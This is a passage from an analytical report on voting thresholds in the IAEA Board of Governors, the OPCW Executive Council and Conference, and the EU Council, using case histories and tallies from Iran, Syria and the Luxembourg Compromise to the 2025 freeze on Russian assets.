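North Korea's second case took about six weeks, compared with about nine months for the first, because the government had expelled the inspectors and there was little to dispute. Syria's case was harder. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and the United States gave the agency its intelligence seven months later. Syria cleared the site and allowed the inspectors a single visit. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor, and 17 members voted to report Syria. Those 17 were less than half of the Board, so the resolution would have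 failed if it had needed a majority of all members.

Iran's first case began in August 2002, when an exile group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board found Iran in noncompliance 37 months later and reported it to the Security Council 133 days after that. The voting rule cannot explain the delay, because the Board needed only a simple majority throughout. Many members, including Washington's European allies, preferred a negotiated suspension of enrichment to a referral. Russia and China abstained in September 2005, then agreed to vote yes in February 2006 on condition that the Council wait a month before acting.

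The second case took much longer. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) dates the agency's investigation to 2018. Inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, where the suspicious activity had taken place before 2003. By June 2024 the director-general, Rafael Grossi, had assessed that Iran had used nuclear material without declaring it. The sponsors still asked first for cooperation and then for the comprehensive report, which arrived on 31 May 2025. The Board made its finding 12 days later.

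The Board took another 454 days to report its finding to the Security Council. Murphy correctly dates the finding to 12 June 2025 and explains that the Board needed a second resolution to report it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) obscures this gap by wrongly placing the finding in June 2026, when the Board demanded an inventory of Iran's uranium.

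This separate second step seems odd under the Statute, because Article XII.C says the Board "shall report" any non-compliance to the Security Council. In the cases of North Korea and Syria, the Board found non-compliance and reported it in a single resolution. With Iran, the sponsors twice separated the finding from the referral, which let them hold the referral back as a threat. After June 2025 they also had less need for a referral, since Britain, France and Germany restored earlier UN sanctions that September through a procedure that no veto could stop.

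The Board's low voting threshold thus did little to speed action, and it could not guarantee consequences. Of the five reports, only the 2006 report on Iran led the Council to impose sanctions, and it was the only one that both Russia and China had voted for on the Board. The Council sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, more than three years after the second report. Murphy and the Arms Control Association judge that the Council is unlikely to act on the September 2026 report, because Russia and China oppose it and can veto any measure.

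### Whether the Iran votes were an abuse

Iran and its allies regard the whole series as political. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026) that Iran dismissed the June 2026 resolution in those terms. A senior Russian diplomat called the September resolution "disgraceful", according to Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board's 'disgraceful' resolution against Iran* (2026). Iran, Russia and China also said that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked turning a technical matter into a political one. Given the wording of Article XII.C, the legal objection is weak unless one rejects the finding itself.

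They attach most weight to the attacks that followed. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined in. According to ABNA's *اولیانوف* (2026), Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador in Vienna, told the Board in November 2026 that the Western powers had pushed the Iranian file into a dead end and that this had led to the attack. He added that Iran had until then been inspected more than any other member.

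The dates are right, but they do not show that the vote caused the strikes. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the Board's finding of non-compliance, and the Board had authorised no force. Still, the attackers could cite that finding as justification. A government deciding whether to accept an agency's jurisdiction may reasonably ask how other states would use a verdict against it, which a voting rule cannot control.

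The finding rested on the secretariat's technical work, and Iran never gave an explanation of the particles that the agency considered credible. Most of the criticism concerns the sponsors' motives and timing. In June 2024 eight states, including Iran, Russia and China, objected in a statement reproduced by USIP that the draft came less than a month after Iran's president had died in a helicopter crash, and just as Grossi's visit to Tehran had got talks moving. These objections concern whether the resolution was wise and do not show that the finding was wrong.

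The charge of selectivity is harder to answer. Al-Manar, Hezbollah's television channel, complains in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* that the agency has never condemned the attacks on nuclear plants under its safeguards. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, likewise blamed the attacks for the present situation in his November 2025 *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*. A coalition with a reliable majority chooses which cases come to a vote, so its verdict on Iran can be accurate while other conduct goes unexamined.

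The resolutions also led to setbacks for the inspectors. After the vote of November 2022, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% at Fordow, a plant deep under a mountain, and it later barred several experienced inspectors. Laura Holgate, then the American ambassador, conceded in 2024 that Iran had answered the Board's resolutions with "escalation instead of cooperation". Iran's critics would reply that it chose to escalate, and that giving in to such threats would encourage other states to make them.

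The sponsors say the votes are the least that a credible agency can do. Wells Griffith, the current American ambassador, said the referral was necessary to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". Their position is in effect an argument against requiring consensus, which would let a single ally shield a violator. China and Russia have voted against every resolution on Iran since 2022, so the Board would have adopted none of them if it had required consensus.

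The February 2006 vote illustrates the risk of a consensus rule better than any example the sponsors have used. Syria, then a Board member, voted against reporting Iran. Judging by the agency's later conclusions, it was very probably building its own secret reactor at Dair Alzour that winter. Under a consensus rule, Syria could have blocked action against Iran, and against itself if the reactor had come to light while it held the seat.

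### The November 2026 session

By the autumn of 2026 the central problem had shifted from the old uranium particles to Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60% before the strikes of June 2025. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to check what is left. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

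Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a report of 13 November in which the agency encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting the inspectors back. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but said that without access it could not rule out diversion of nuclear material. Grossi told the Board the following week that in the past quarter his staff had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

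*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors' return. Iran, Russia and China replied in a joint statement that normal inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances against new ones. Accounts of the session mention no vote.

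The Board reported Iran in September, so it has few formal measures left. It can cut technical assistance or recommend that the General Conference suspend Iran's membership privileges. Suspension would need a two-thirds majority of the states voting there.

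## The Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention and its two-thirds rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 members to declare and destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its Executive Council does much the same job as the IAEA Board, but substantive decisions need yes votes from two-thirds of all its members. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote, whereas at the IAEA it does not count against a resolution.

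### Two bodies with different counting bases

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the Council 41 seats. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member state, elects Council members for two-year terms. Western states get ten seats, Africa and Asia nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five, and one seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions, but no state has a permanent seat.

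A proposal on a matter of substance needs votes from two-thirds of the Council's 41 members, or 28, so any 14 members can block it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Procedural questions need 21 votes. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, it counts as substantive unless 28 of them decide otherwise, so a narrow majority cannot pass a sanction by calling it procedural. A few decisions have their own threshold, such as blocking a challenge inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. Article VIII does not require the Council to seek consensus, but the OPCW says consensus has generally guided it in practice.

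The Conference, by contrast, has to try for consensus. If members cannot agree, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours, seeks a compromise and reports back. Members then decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. They used this rule in 2002 to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general.

Both bodies therefore need two-thirds, but as more members abstain, the Council needs a larger and larger share of the votes cast.

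| Council members abstaining or absent | Yes votes needed | Share of votes cast | Yes votes needed under the Conference's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 of 41 | 68% | 28 |
| 5 | 28 of 36 | 78% | 24 |
| 9 | 28 of 32 | 88% | 22 |
| 13 | 28 of 28 | 100% | 19 |
| 14 | Cannot pass | – | 18 |

Each body's voting rule suits its attendance. *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that Council members keep permanent missions in The Hague, but many other states do not. When the Conference voted on Syria in April 2021, only 136 of the 193 members took part. Under the Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, 129 of those 136 would have had to vote yes.

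The Council acted repeatedly on Syria while the UN Security Council was deadlocked, because no single government can block its decisions. It did so despite scoring very low on Coleman's measure of a body's ability to act. Only 1.4% of the possible combinations of votes reach the required 28 out of 41, compared with 2.6% for the Security Council.

### Syria and the vote of 2016

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over poison gas attacks, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the stockpile Syria declared. The attacks resumed in 2014. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but it had no authority to say who had used it. With no culprit named, the Council could still agree, and in November 2015 it adopted by consensus a decision expressing grave concern at the mission's findings (OPCW, 2015).

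The agreement broke down once investigators named those responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council had unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify them, and it attributed attacks to Syrian forces and Islamic State. The United States wanted the Executive Council to respond with a decision that mentioned sanctions. Weeks of talks failed to produce consensus, mainly because of Russian objections, according to a source quoted in The New Arab's *Watchdog slams Syrian regime, IS for toxic arms use*. VOV's *Watchdog condemns Syrian government, IS use of banned chemical weapons* reports that Spain then drafted a compromise that dropped the reference to sanctions.

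On 11 November 2016 the Council passed Spain's text with 28 votes, exactly the number it needed. China, Iran, Russia and Sudan voted no, and nine members abstained. The OPCW did not yet publish such tallies, so these figures come from anonymous sources quoted by news agencies.

The need for 28 votes probably helped to weaken the text, because the sponsors needed every supporter. *UN Extends Syria CW Investigation*, in Arms Control Today, cites American officials as saying that a number of countries thought only the Security Council should impose punishment. Under the IAEA's rule, the sponsors could have kept the sanctions and let those countries abstain. But some of the softening may date from the earlier, unpromising attempt to win Russia's support. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2016) said that Russia could not accept even an expression of "deep concern" about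 the investigators' conclusions. A consensus rule would have prevented any decision that took those conclusions seriously.

A year later the investigators held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in the Security Council, and the joint investigation ended.

### Russia's proposal of April 2018

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia. At a special Council session in April, Russia proposed that the two countries investigate the case jointly, which Britain called "ludicrous". Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained, according to *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo from the Foundation for Defense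 of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

The proposal would have failed under any of the rules described so far, including the IAEA's, so it is weak evidence that a high threshold protects an agency from manipulation. Seventeen governments abstained, preferring not to choose between the two sides, and with that many abstentions no proposal about Salisbury could have reached 28 votes.

### The Conference creates its own investigators

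States that wanted to know who was behind the attacks in Syria then turned to the Conference. Eleven of them asked for a special session, and the request received more than the 64 statements of support it needed (OPCW, 2018). The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists the yes and no votes by country. Members had to vote even on the agenda, which passed by 98 to 9. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the main draft, which came from Britain, but none of the amendments won more than 23 votes. Russia and China had a rival draft but withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi.

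On 27 June 2018 the British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi withdrew its own. With 106 votes cast, the British draft needed 71 to pass. The official report does not record abstentions; SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts 26 and The Trench 27. The decision set up an Investigation and Identification Team inside the OPCW to identify who carried out the attacks, except in cases the joint investigators had already settled.

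The sponsors got round a veto in one body by winning a vote in another. This depended on how the majority was counted, because their 82 votes came from only 42% of the OPCW's members. The Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) sets out the main objection, that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the joint investigators' work, on which the Security Council had passed no resolution. The objection has some force as a complaint about changing forums, but Article VIII allows the Conference to consider any matter within the scope of the Convention, including the powers of the secretariat, and to take the measures needed to ensure compliance.

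CBW Events, a project that reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons, links the June vote to the failure of the Convention's review conference that November to agree on a final report. The main obstacle was disagreement about assigning blame for attacks. The Trench also cites the American refusal to recognise Palestine as a member.

The Council's threshold also delayed the 2019 budget that autumn. The first vote fell just short of two-thirds, and the budget passed at a later meeting by 29 to 3 with 7 abstentions, CBW Events reports. The OPCW's annual budgets now included money for the new team, and the failed first vote suggests that the team's creation might have failed in the Council.

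### The ultimatum and the suspension

In its first report, issued in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Forty delegations, including France's, then asked the Council to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose any others it still had and correct its original declaration. The decision also provided for inspections twice a year at two Syrian air bases, according to *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Masterson, 2020).

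The vote on 9 July 2020 was 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions, and 28 votes in favour were needed. The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) lists China, Iran and Russia as voting no, and Algeria, Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates as abstaining. If two of the 29 had abstained instead, the demand on Syria would have failed even though nine-tenths of the votes cast were in favour.

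The list also shows how broad a coalition the rule required. The Western and Eastern European groups supplied 14 of the 29 votes, and Africa, Asia and Latin America supplied the other 15, including the votes of all seven Latin American members. Masterson reports that Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador in Vienna, still called everything about the decision "politically motivated", as did a senior Chinese official.

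In October 2020 the Council passed the next year's budget, which also funded the investigators, by 33 to 3 with 5 abstentions. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* lists Bangladesh, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates among the yes votes, although all four had abstained on the ultimatum in July. This suggests that governments had not abstained simply out of loyalty to Syria's allies. The Conference passed the budget by 103 to 14 with 13 abstentions, after the compulsory 24-hour delay.

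After Syria missed the deadline, France proposed, with the support of 46 states, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Negotiations on a consensus text failed. On 21 April 2021 the Conference adopted the suspension by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, the first time it had punished a member in this way. Asharq Al-Awsat reported the same figures, citing OPCW officials.

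| Date | Body | Yes–no–abstained | Yes votes needed | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2016 | Council | 28–4–9 | 28 | Condemn the use of chemical weapons by Syria and Islamic State |
| April 2018 | Council | 6–15–17 | 28 | Investigate the Salisbury poisoning jointly with Russia (failed) |
| 27 June 2018 | Conference | 82–24–26 | 71 | Create the Investigation and Identification Team |
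| 9 July 2020 | Council | 29–3–9 | 28 | Give Syria 90 days to comply |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference | 87–15–34 | 68 | Suspend Syria's rights |

The 87 yes votes were 85% of the votes cast but only 64% of the votes and abstentions together. If abstentions had counted towards the total, the suspension would have needed 91 votes and failed. The Trench notes that supporters outnumbered opponents in every region, which undercuts Syria's claim of a Western plot. But only in the Western and Eastern European groups did a majority of all members vote yes. In Africa, 11 of 52 members voted yes, one voted no and 16 abstained.

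Four years and five months passed between the Council's first condemnation and the suspension. The OPCW's voting rules probably explain only a small part of this delay. After Russia's veto, the sponsors needed seven months to get a replacement for the joint investigators, and the new team took 22 months to issue a report. The pandemic then split the 2020 Conference into two sessions, with the Syrian question left for the second. The delay would have been longer if the Conference had based its voting threshold on all its members.

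### Cases that never reached a vote

FDD regards the two-thirds rule and the open ballot as strengths because they allow the OPCW to work better than bodies in which one member or a small minority can block decisions. Up to early 2021, Russia had delayed the OPCW's decisions but had not halted its work. FDD concedes that states rarely propose a decision unless they know they have the votes. A list of passed and failed proposals therefore leaves out those that governments gave up on in advance.

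Russia's conduct is the clearest example. OPCW laboratories confirmed that Novichok nerve agents were used against Skripal and, in August 2020, against the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Yet by April 2021 no member had asked the Council to condemn Russia or to inspect the sites involved. In March 2021, 16 Council members issued a joint statement calling on Russia to disclose the circumstances of the attack on Navalny. Another 29 countries supported the statement but had no seats on the Council. The 16 signatories were 12 short of the 28 votes needed, though some members that did not sign might have voted yes. The threshold was not the only obstacle. FDD warns that suspending Russia could push it out of the Convention, and a lower threshold would not remove that risk.

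### Syria since the fall of Assad

The suspension did not make Bashar al-Assad's government cooperate. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and records to the inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The following month Syria amended its 2013 declaration. The weapons found support the majority's 2020 conclusion about hidden weapons, though they do not show who carried out each attack.

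The 2021 decision was to stay in force until the director-general reported that Syria had completed everything the Council had demanded. Such a report would have ended the suspension without a vote. But 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still open on 29 June 2026, according to *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* by Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Restoring Syria's rights before such a report required a new decision, which also needed a two-thirds majority.

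Members changed the condition in stages. In October 2025 the Council encouraged the Conference to reconsider. On 28 November the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights in light of any progress made, a decision that sets no precedent, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The Council restored those rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar proposed the decision with 66 other sponsors, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The Council also approved plans for destroying some of the newly declared stockpile, and Syria's obligations continue.

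The threshold did no harm here because nobody objected. But any 14 Council members could have abstained and left the new government without voting rights because of its predecessor's offences. Once a sanction without an end date is in place, a high threshold makes the sanction harder to lift instead of protecting the accused state.

### The IAEA's Iran votes under the Council's rule

Two-thirds of the IAEA Board's 35 members, rounded up, is 24. The next table applies that requirement to the ten Iran resolutions whose vote tallies appeared earlier.

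| Resolution | Yes votes | Share of votes cast | Under the Council's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 96% | Fails by 2 |
| February 2006 | 27 | 90% | Passes |
| June 2022 | 30 | 94% | Passes |
| November 2022 | 26 | 93% | Passes |
| June 2024 | 20 | 91% | Fails by 4 |
| November 2024 | 19 | 86% | Fails by 5 |
| June 2025 | 19 | 86% | Fails by 5 |
| November 2025 | 19 | 86% | Fails by 5 |
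| June 2026 | 21 | 88% | Fails by 3 |
| September 2026 | 23 | 88% | Fails by 1 |

No resolution since 2022 would have passed. The Board would not have found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and the referral to the Security Council in September 2026 would have failed by one vote, though it won 88% of the votes cast. The 2011 report on Syria would have fallen seven votes short, while both reports on North Korea would have passed.

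The recount is only indicative, because governments would have behaved differently under another rule. At the IAEA, a government that privately wants a resolution to pass can abstain without endangering it, and so avoid a quarrel with Iran. If abstaining worked as a no, some of these governments would presumably have voted yes. Sponsors would also have had a reason to keep negotiating after they had a simple majority. In September 2026 they needed only one of the eight abstaining members, and a softer text or another week of calls might have been enough. Finding five more votes for the June 2025 resolution would have been much harder.

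The OPCW's record allows a rough check of the theory, since some governments voted on Syria under both rules. Mexico voted yes in the Council in July 2020, when abstaining would have counted against the ultimatum, and abstained in the Conference in April 2021, when abstaining did not count against the measure. That fits the theory, although the later decision imposed a punishment that the earlier one had only threatened. The nine governments that abstained in the Council fit it less well, since they abstained even though this worked as a no, and none of them voted yes in the Conference nine months later. Some governments that abstain do not want to support the measure, whatever the counting base.

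The Council's rule would also have made Iran's lobbying easier. If a decision required 24 of 35 votes, Iran would need to persuade only 12 governments to abstain or miss the meeting, which is a much smaller favour to ask than the no votes it needs now.

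## Qualified majority in the EU Council, from the Luxembourg Compromise to the double majority

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states adopt EU laws, usually jointly with the European Parliament. They decide most matters by qualified majority, which since 2014 has normally meant at least 55% of the states representing at least 65% of the population. As in the OPCW's Executive Council, the threshold is calculated from the whole membership, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Unlike IAEA or OPCW decisions, EU laws have force inside the member states, and the Court of Justice can rule against a government that ignores them.

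### The empty chair

The Council began in 1958 as an organ of the European Economic Community, which had six members. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. Of the 64 possible combinations of yes and no votes, 14 passed a proposal, or 22%, which is Coleman's measure of a body's power to act. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other members all had an even number of votes and so could never total exactly 11.

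The founding treaty postponed majority voting on many subjects, including agriculture, until 1 January 1966. In 1965 the Commission, under Walter Hallstein, proposed a way of financing the common agricultural policy that would also have given the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more say over the budget. President Charles de Gaulle of France rejected the plan and also wanted to stop the move to majority voting. From July 1965 France left its seat in the Council empty. According to *Spanning the river*, a history of the crisis, France threatened to leave the Community, and the German election that September and the French one in December helped to end the dispute.

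In January 1966 the six governments reached a settlement, the Luxembourg Compromise, whose wording Die Welt printed in *Compromise in Luxembourg* (1966). When a majority could decide on a Commission proposal but "very important interests" of one or more members were at stake, ministers would try, within a reasonable period, to find a solution that all could accept. The French delegation recorded its view that in such cases discussion had to continue until everyone agreed. All six delegations noted that they differed over what to do if they could not agree completely, but that this difference need not keep the Community from resuming its work.

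Only the French statement amounted to a veto. The other five had agreed to seek consensus for a while, but not to give up voting afterwards. They did promise to decide a list of pending farm matters by common consent, including the prices of milk, beef and sugar. France also dropped or softened several of its demands. For instance, it had wanted the Commission to consult governments before making any important proposal, which would have given France a veto at an even earlier stage, but the final text only called such contacts desirable. *Spanning the river* judges the outcome a draw in which no government got its way and all could claim victory.

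In practice, the French view prevailed. The text did not define a vital interest or name anyone to judge whether a government had one (CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, 1997). According to a later CVCE account (2013), governments used the Compromise to make unanimity the normal procedure, contrary to its literal meaning, and even to block decisions on minor issues. The treaty still set the threshold at 12 of 17 votes, but members had become unwilling to outvote one another, probably because each expected to need the same favour one day.

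### The farm price vote of 1982

By 1982 the Community had ten members with 63 votes in total, and a proposal needed 45 to pass. Britain was holding up that year's farm prices to obtain a cut in its payments to the Community budget, and it invoked the Luxembourg Compromise. On 18 May the Belgian chair called a vote anyway. Britain, Denmark and Greece refused to take part, the last two to defend the right to a veto. The remaining seven members had exactly 45 votes, so the prices passed, but they would have failed if even Luxembourg, with two votes, had abstained.

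France voted with the majority, although it had insisted on the veto in 1966. It argued that Britain's vital interest lay in the budget, not in the farm prices it was blocking. There was no arbiter, so the majority could decide for itself whether a vital interest was at stake. A month later the British government conceded in Parliament that the Compromise "is not a legal document", as Hansard's *HC Deb 15 June 1982 vol 25 c272W* (1982) records.

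The vote weakened the veto but did not end it. The Single European Act, a treaty in force from July 1987, brought a larger change. Governments wanted to remove barriers to trade within the Community by the end of 1992, which required hundreds of new laws, and they accepted qualified majority voting for most of them. They kept unanimity for taxation, the free movement of people and the rights of workers. Also in 1987, the Council changed its procedure so that a simple majority of members could make the chair call a vote. Until then, a chair who disliked voting could let a discussion run on.

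### Ioannina and the Nice weights

Before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, Britain tried to keep the Council's blocking minority at 23 votes rather than let it rise to 26 with the enlargement. Foreign ministers meeting in Ioannina, Greece, in March 1994 agreed that if opponents had 23 to 25 votes, the Council would continue talks for a "reasonable period" before voting. According to European Voice, the formula was meant to give the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, an honourable retreat, and ministers first invoked it at a meeting on agriculture. Under a similar rule today, a group of states with at least 55% of the number or population needed for a blocking minority can ask for further talks.

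The Treaty of Nice introduced new vote weights. According to vLex's *Council of Ministers*, from November 2004 a proposal needed 232 of 321 votes, and its supporters had to represent 62% of the EU's population. A majority of states also had to be in favour, and the Council checked the population condition only if a member asked. The weights came from hard bargaining. Germany had 29 votes, the same as France, Italy and Britain, despite having over 20 million more people than any of them. Spain and Poland each had 27, with about half of Germany's population. Both defended these weights firmly, and negotiations on a new treaty broke down in December 2003 partly over this issue.

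From 2007, the EU's 27 members needed 255 of 345 votes for a qualified majority. Coleman's measure is the share of possible vote combinations that would pass a proposal. Published calculations put it at about 2% under the Nice rule, slightly below the figure for the UN Security Council, and at about 13% under the double majority that replaced it. Yet the EU Council kept passing laws after the enlargements of 2004 and 2007, while the Security Council has often been deadlocked. Coleman's measure misses this difference because it treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, and ministers who meet every few weeks and need one another's help on other subjects seldom vote that way.

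### How the double majority works

The Treaty of Lisbon replaced the weights with a double majority, in use since November 2014, although any member could still demand the Nice rules until March 2017. If the Council acts on a proposal from the Commission or from the EU's foreign policy chief, who is called the High Representative, the proposal passes under these conditions:

- At least 55% of the members vote yes, which in a union of 27 means 15 states.
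- Those states represent at least 65% of the EU's population.
- If the population condition fails because fewer than four members withheld their support, the proposal passes anyway.

Without such a proposal, the requirement rises to 72% of the members, or 20 states, which must still represent 65% of the population. Eight states, rather than 13, can then block a measure regardless of their population. If a treaty lets only some members vote, as on certain matters about the euro, the Council calculates the percentages from those members alone.

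The Council updates the population figures every year. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the total for 2026 as 452,162,974 people, which puts the 65% threshold at 293,905,933. Germany has 18.47% of the population, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%. If these three vote no and all the others vote yes, the supporters represent 53.2% of the population, short of the threshold. The proposal still passes, because a blocking minority must have at least four members. If Malta, with 574,250 inhabitants, also votes no or abstains, the proposal fails.

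| Members voting no or abstaining | Members in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53.2% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 53.0% | Fails |
| The 12 least populous states | 15 | 91.8% | Passes |
| The 13 least populous states | 14 | 90.4% | Fails |
| All except the five most populous states | 5 | 66.0% | Fails |

The population condition stops many small states from outvoting most of the EU's people, and the minimum number of states stops the five largest members from deciding for the rest. Thirteen states that together have less than a tenth of the population can block a proposal if none of them votes for it.

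A government that dislikes a measure but does not want to stop it can safely abstain on sanctions, which need unanimity, but abstaining on an environmental law helps the opponents.

### Why ministers seldom outvote one another

Political scientists who have counted the Council's published votes find that about two-thirds to four-fifths of the decisions open to a qualified majority pass with nobody against. The share depends on the period and on whether abstentions count as opposition.

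The voting rule still matters. The presidency, which rotates among the member states every six months, usually calls a vote on a law only after working out that no blocking minority remains. A minister who is sure to lose has a reason to accept a small concession and vote yes. Under unanimity the same minister could hold out for far more, as Buchanan and Tullock predicted. Some ministers vote no mainly so that voters at home can see it. The count also leaves out proposals that the Commission withdrew, or that governments left pending for years because they lacked the votes.

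The Council therefore reaches consensus much as the IAEA Board used to, while everyone knows that a majority could decide. In the next two cases, the majority used that power against members with strong objections.

### The relocation vote of 2015

In the summer of 2015 hundreds of thousands of asylum seekers arrived in Greece and Italy. Interior ministers first agreed to relocate 40,000 of them to other member states, with each government choosing how many to accept. On 22 September they voted to move another 120,000 people under quotas. Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted no and Finland abstained. Together, these five countries had about a tenth of the EU's population, far too little for a blocking minority.

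Hungary and Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. The Court dismissed their cases in September 2017, finding that the treaty's article on migration emergencies allowed the Council to act by qualified majority. Hungary still took nobody, and neither did Poland. Czechia took 12 people. In April 2020, two and a half years after the scheme had ended, the Court ruled that all three had broken EU law. Governments relocated fewer than 35,000 people under the two schemes combined.

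The voting rule accounts for only part of this failure. Poland had voted yes, but a new government, elected a month later, refused to carry out the decision. Romania had voted no but then accepted several hundred people. Some states that supported the quotas fell far short of them. A unanimity rule would have prevented the quotas and perhaps led to another voluntary scheme with fewer places, so it is hard to say that it would have helped the asylum seekers more.

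Still, the vote damaged trust among the governments and made most of them wary of repeating it. When the EU reformed its asylum laws in 2024, the Council again used a qualified majority, over the opposition of Hungary and Poland. But the new law lets each state choose between accepting people, paying money and giving other support. The majority could order a government to accept refugees but could not make it comply quickly. An AI agency would likewise depend on the cooperation of the government whose laboratories it wanted to inspect.

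### Keeping Russian assets frozen without unanimity

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze the reserves that the Russian central bank held in Europe. Sanctions like this one belong to foreign policy, in which each member has a veto, so all 27 governments had to renew the freeze every six months (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). A single refusal would have ended it and let the bank recover about €210 billion. Hungary and Slovakia both had governments friendly to Moscow, and Cook (2025), of the Associated Press, reported that the EU wanted to prevent them from blocking the use of the money to support Ukraine.

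On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to ban the return of the Russian assets. This article allows emergency measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, without a vote in the European Parliament. The result was 25 votes to two, according to an EU official quoted in Espreso's *EU greenlights procedure to permanently freeze Russian assets*. The official did not name the two, but they were presumably Hungary and Slovakia, which together have 3.3% of the EU's population.

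*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025), which contains the ban, presents the freeze as an economic measure. According to the regulation, Russia would spend any returned money on the war and on hostile acts inside the EU, such as sabotage and drone flights, which would harm the European economy. In support, the regulation cites the cost of the war so far, including more than €365 billion that governments spent to shield households and companies from high energy prices.

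It also reverses the default outcome. The freeze now continues until the Council amends the regulation, on a proposal from the Commission. It is to end when Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and ceased to pose a serious risk to the EU economy. The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU’s Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026) describes a renewal by qualified majority every six months, but the regulation requires only a yearly review by the Commission. Under the old rule one government could have ended the freeze. Now a blocking minority can keep it in place even if most governments want to lift it. (The EU applies a reversed threshold more openly to budget sanctions, which stand unless a qualified majority rejects them.)

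Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the step "unlawful" and said that Brussels was crossing the Rubicon. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta supported it, but Kreilinger reports that they attached a statement to the minutes saying that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Belgium had the most at stake, because Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, holds most of the assets. These four could not have stopped the measure even by voting no with Hungary and Slovakia, because the six would have had only about 21% of the population, on the 2026 figures, and 21 states would still have been in favour.

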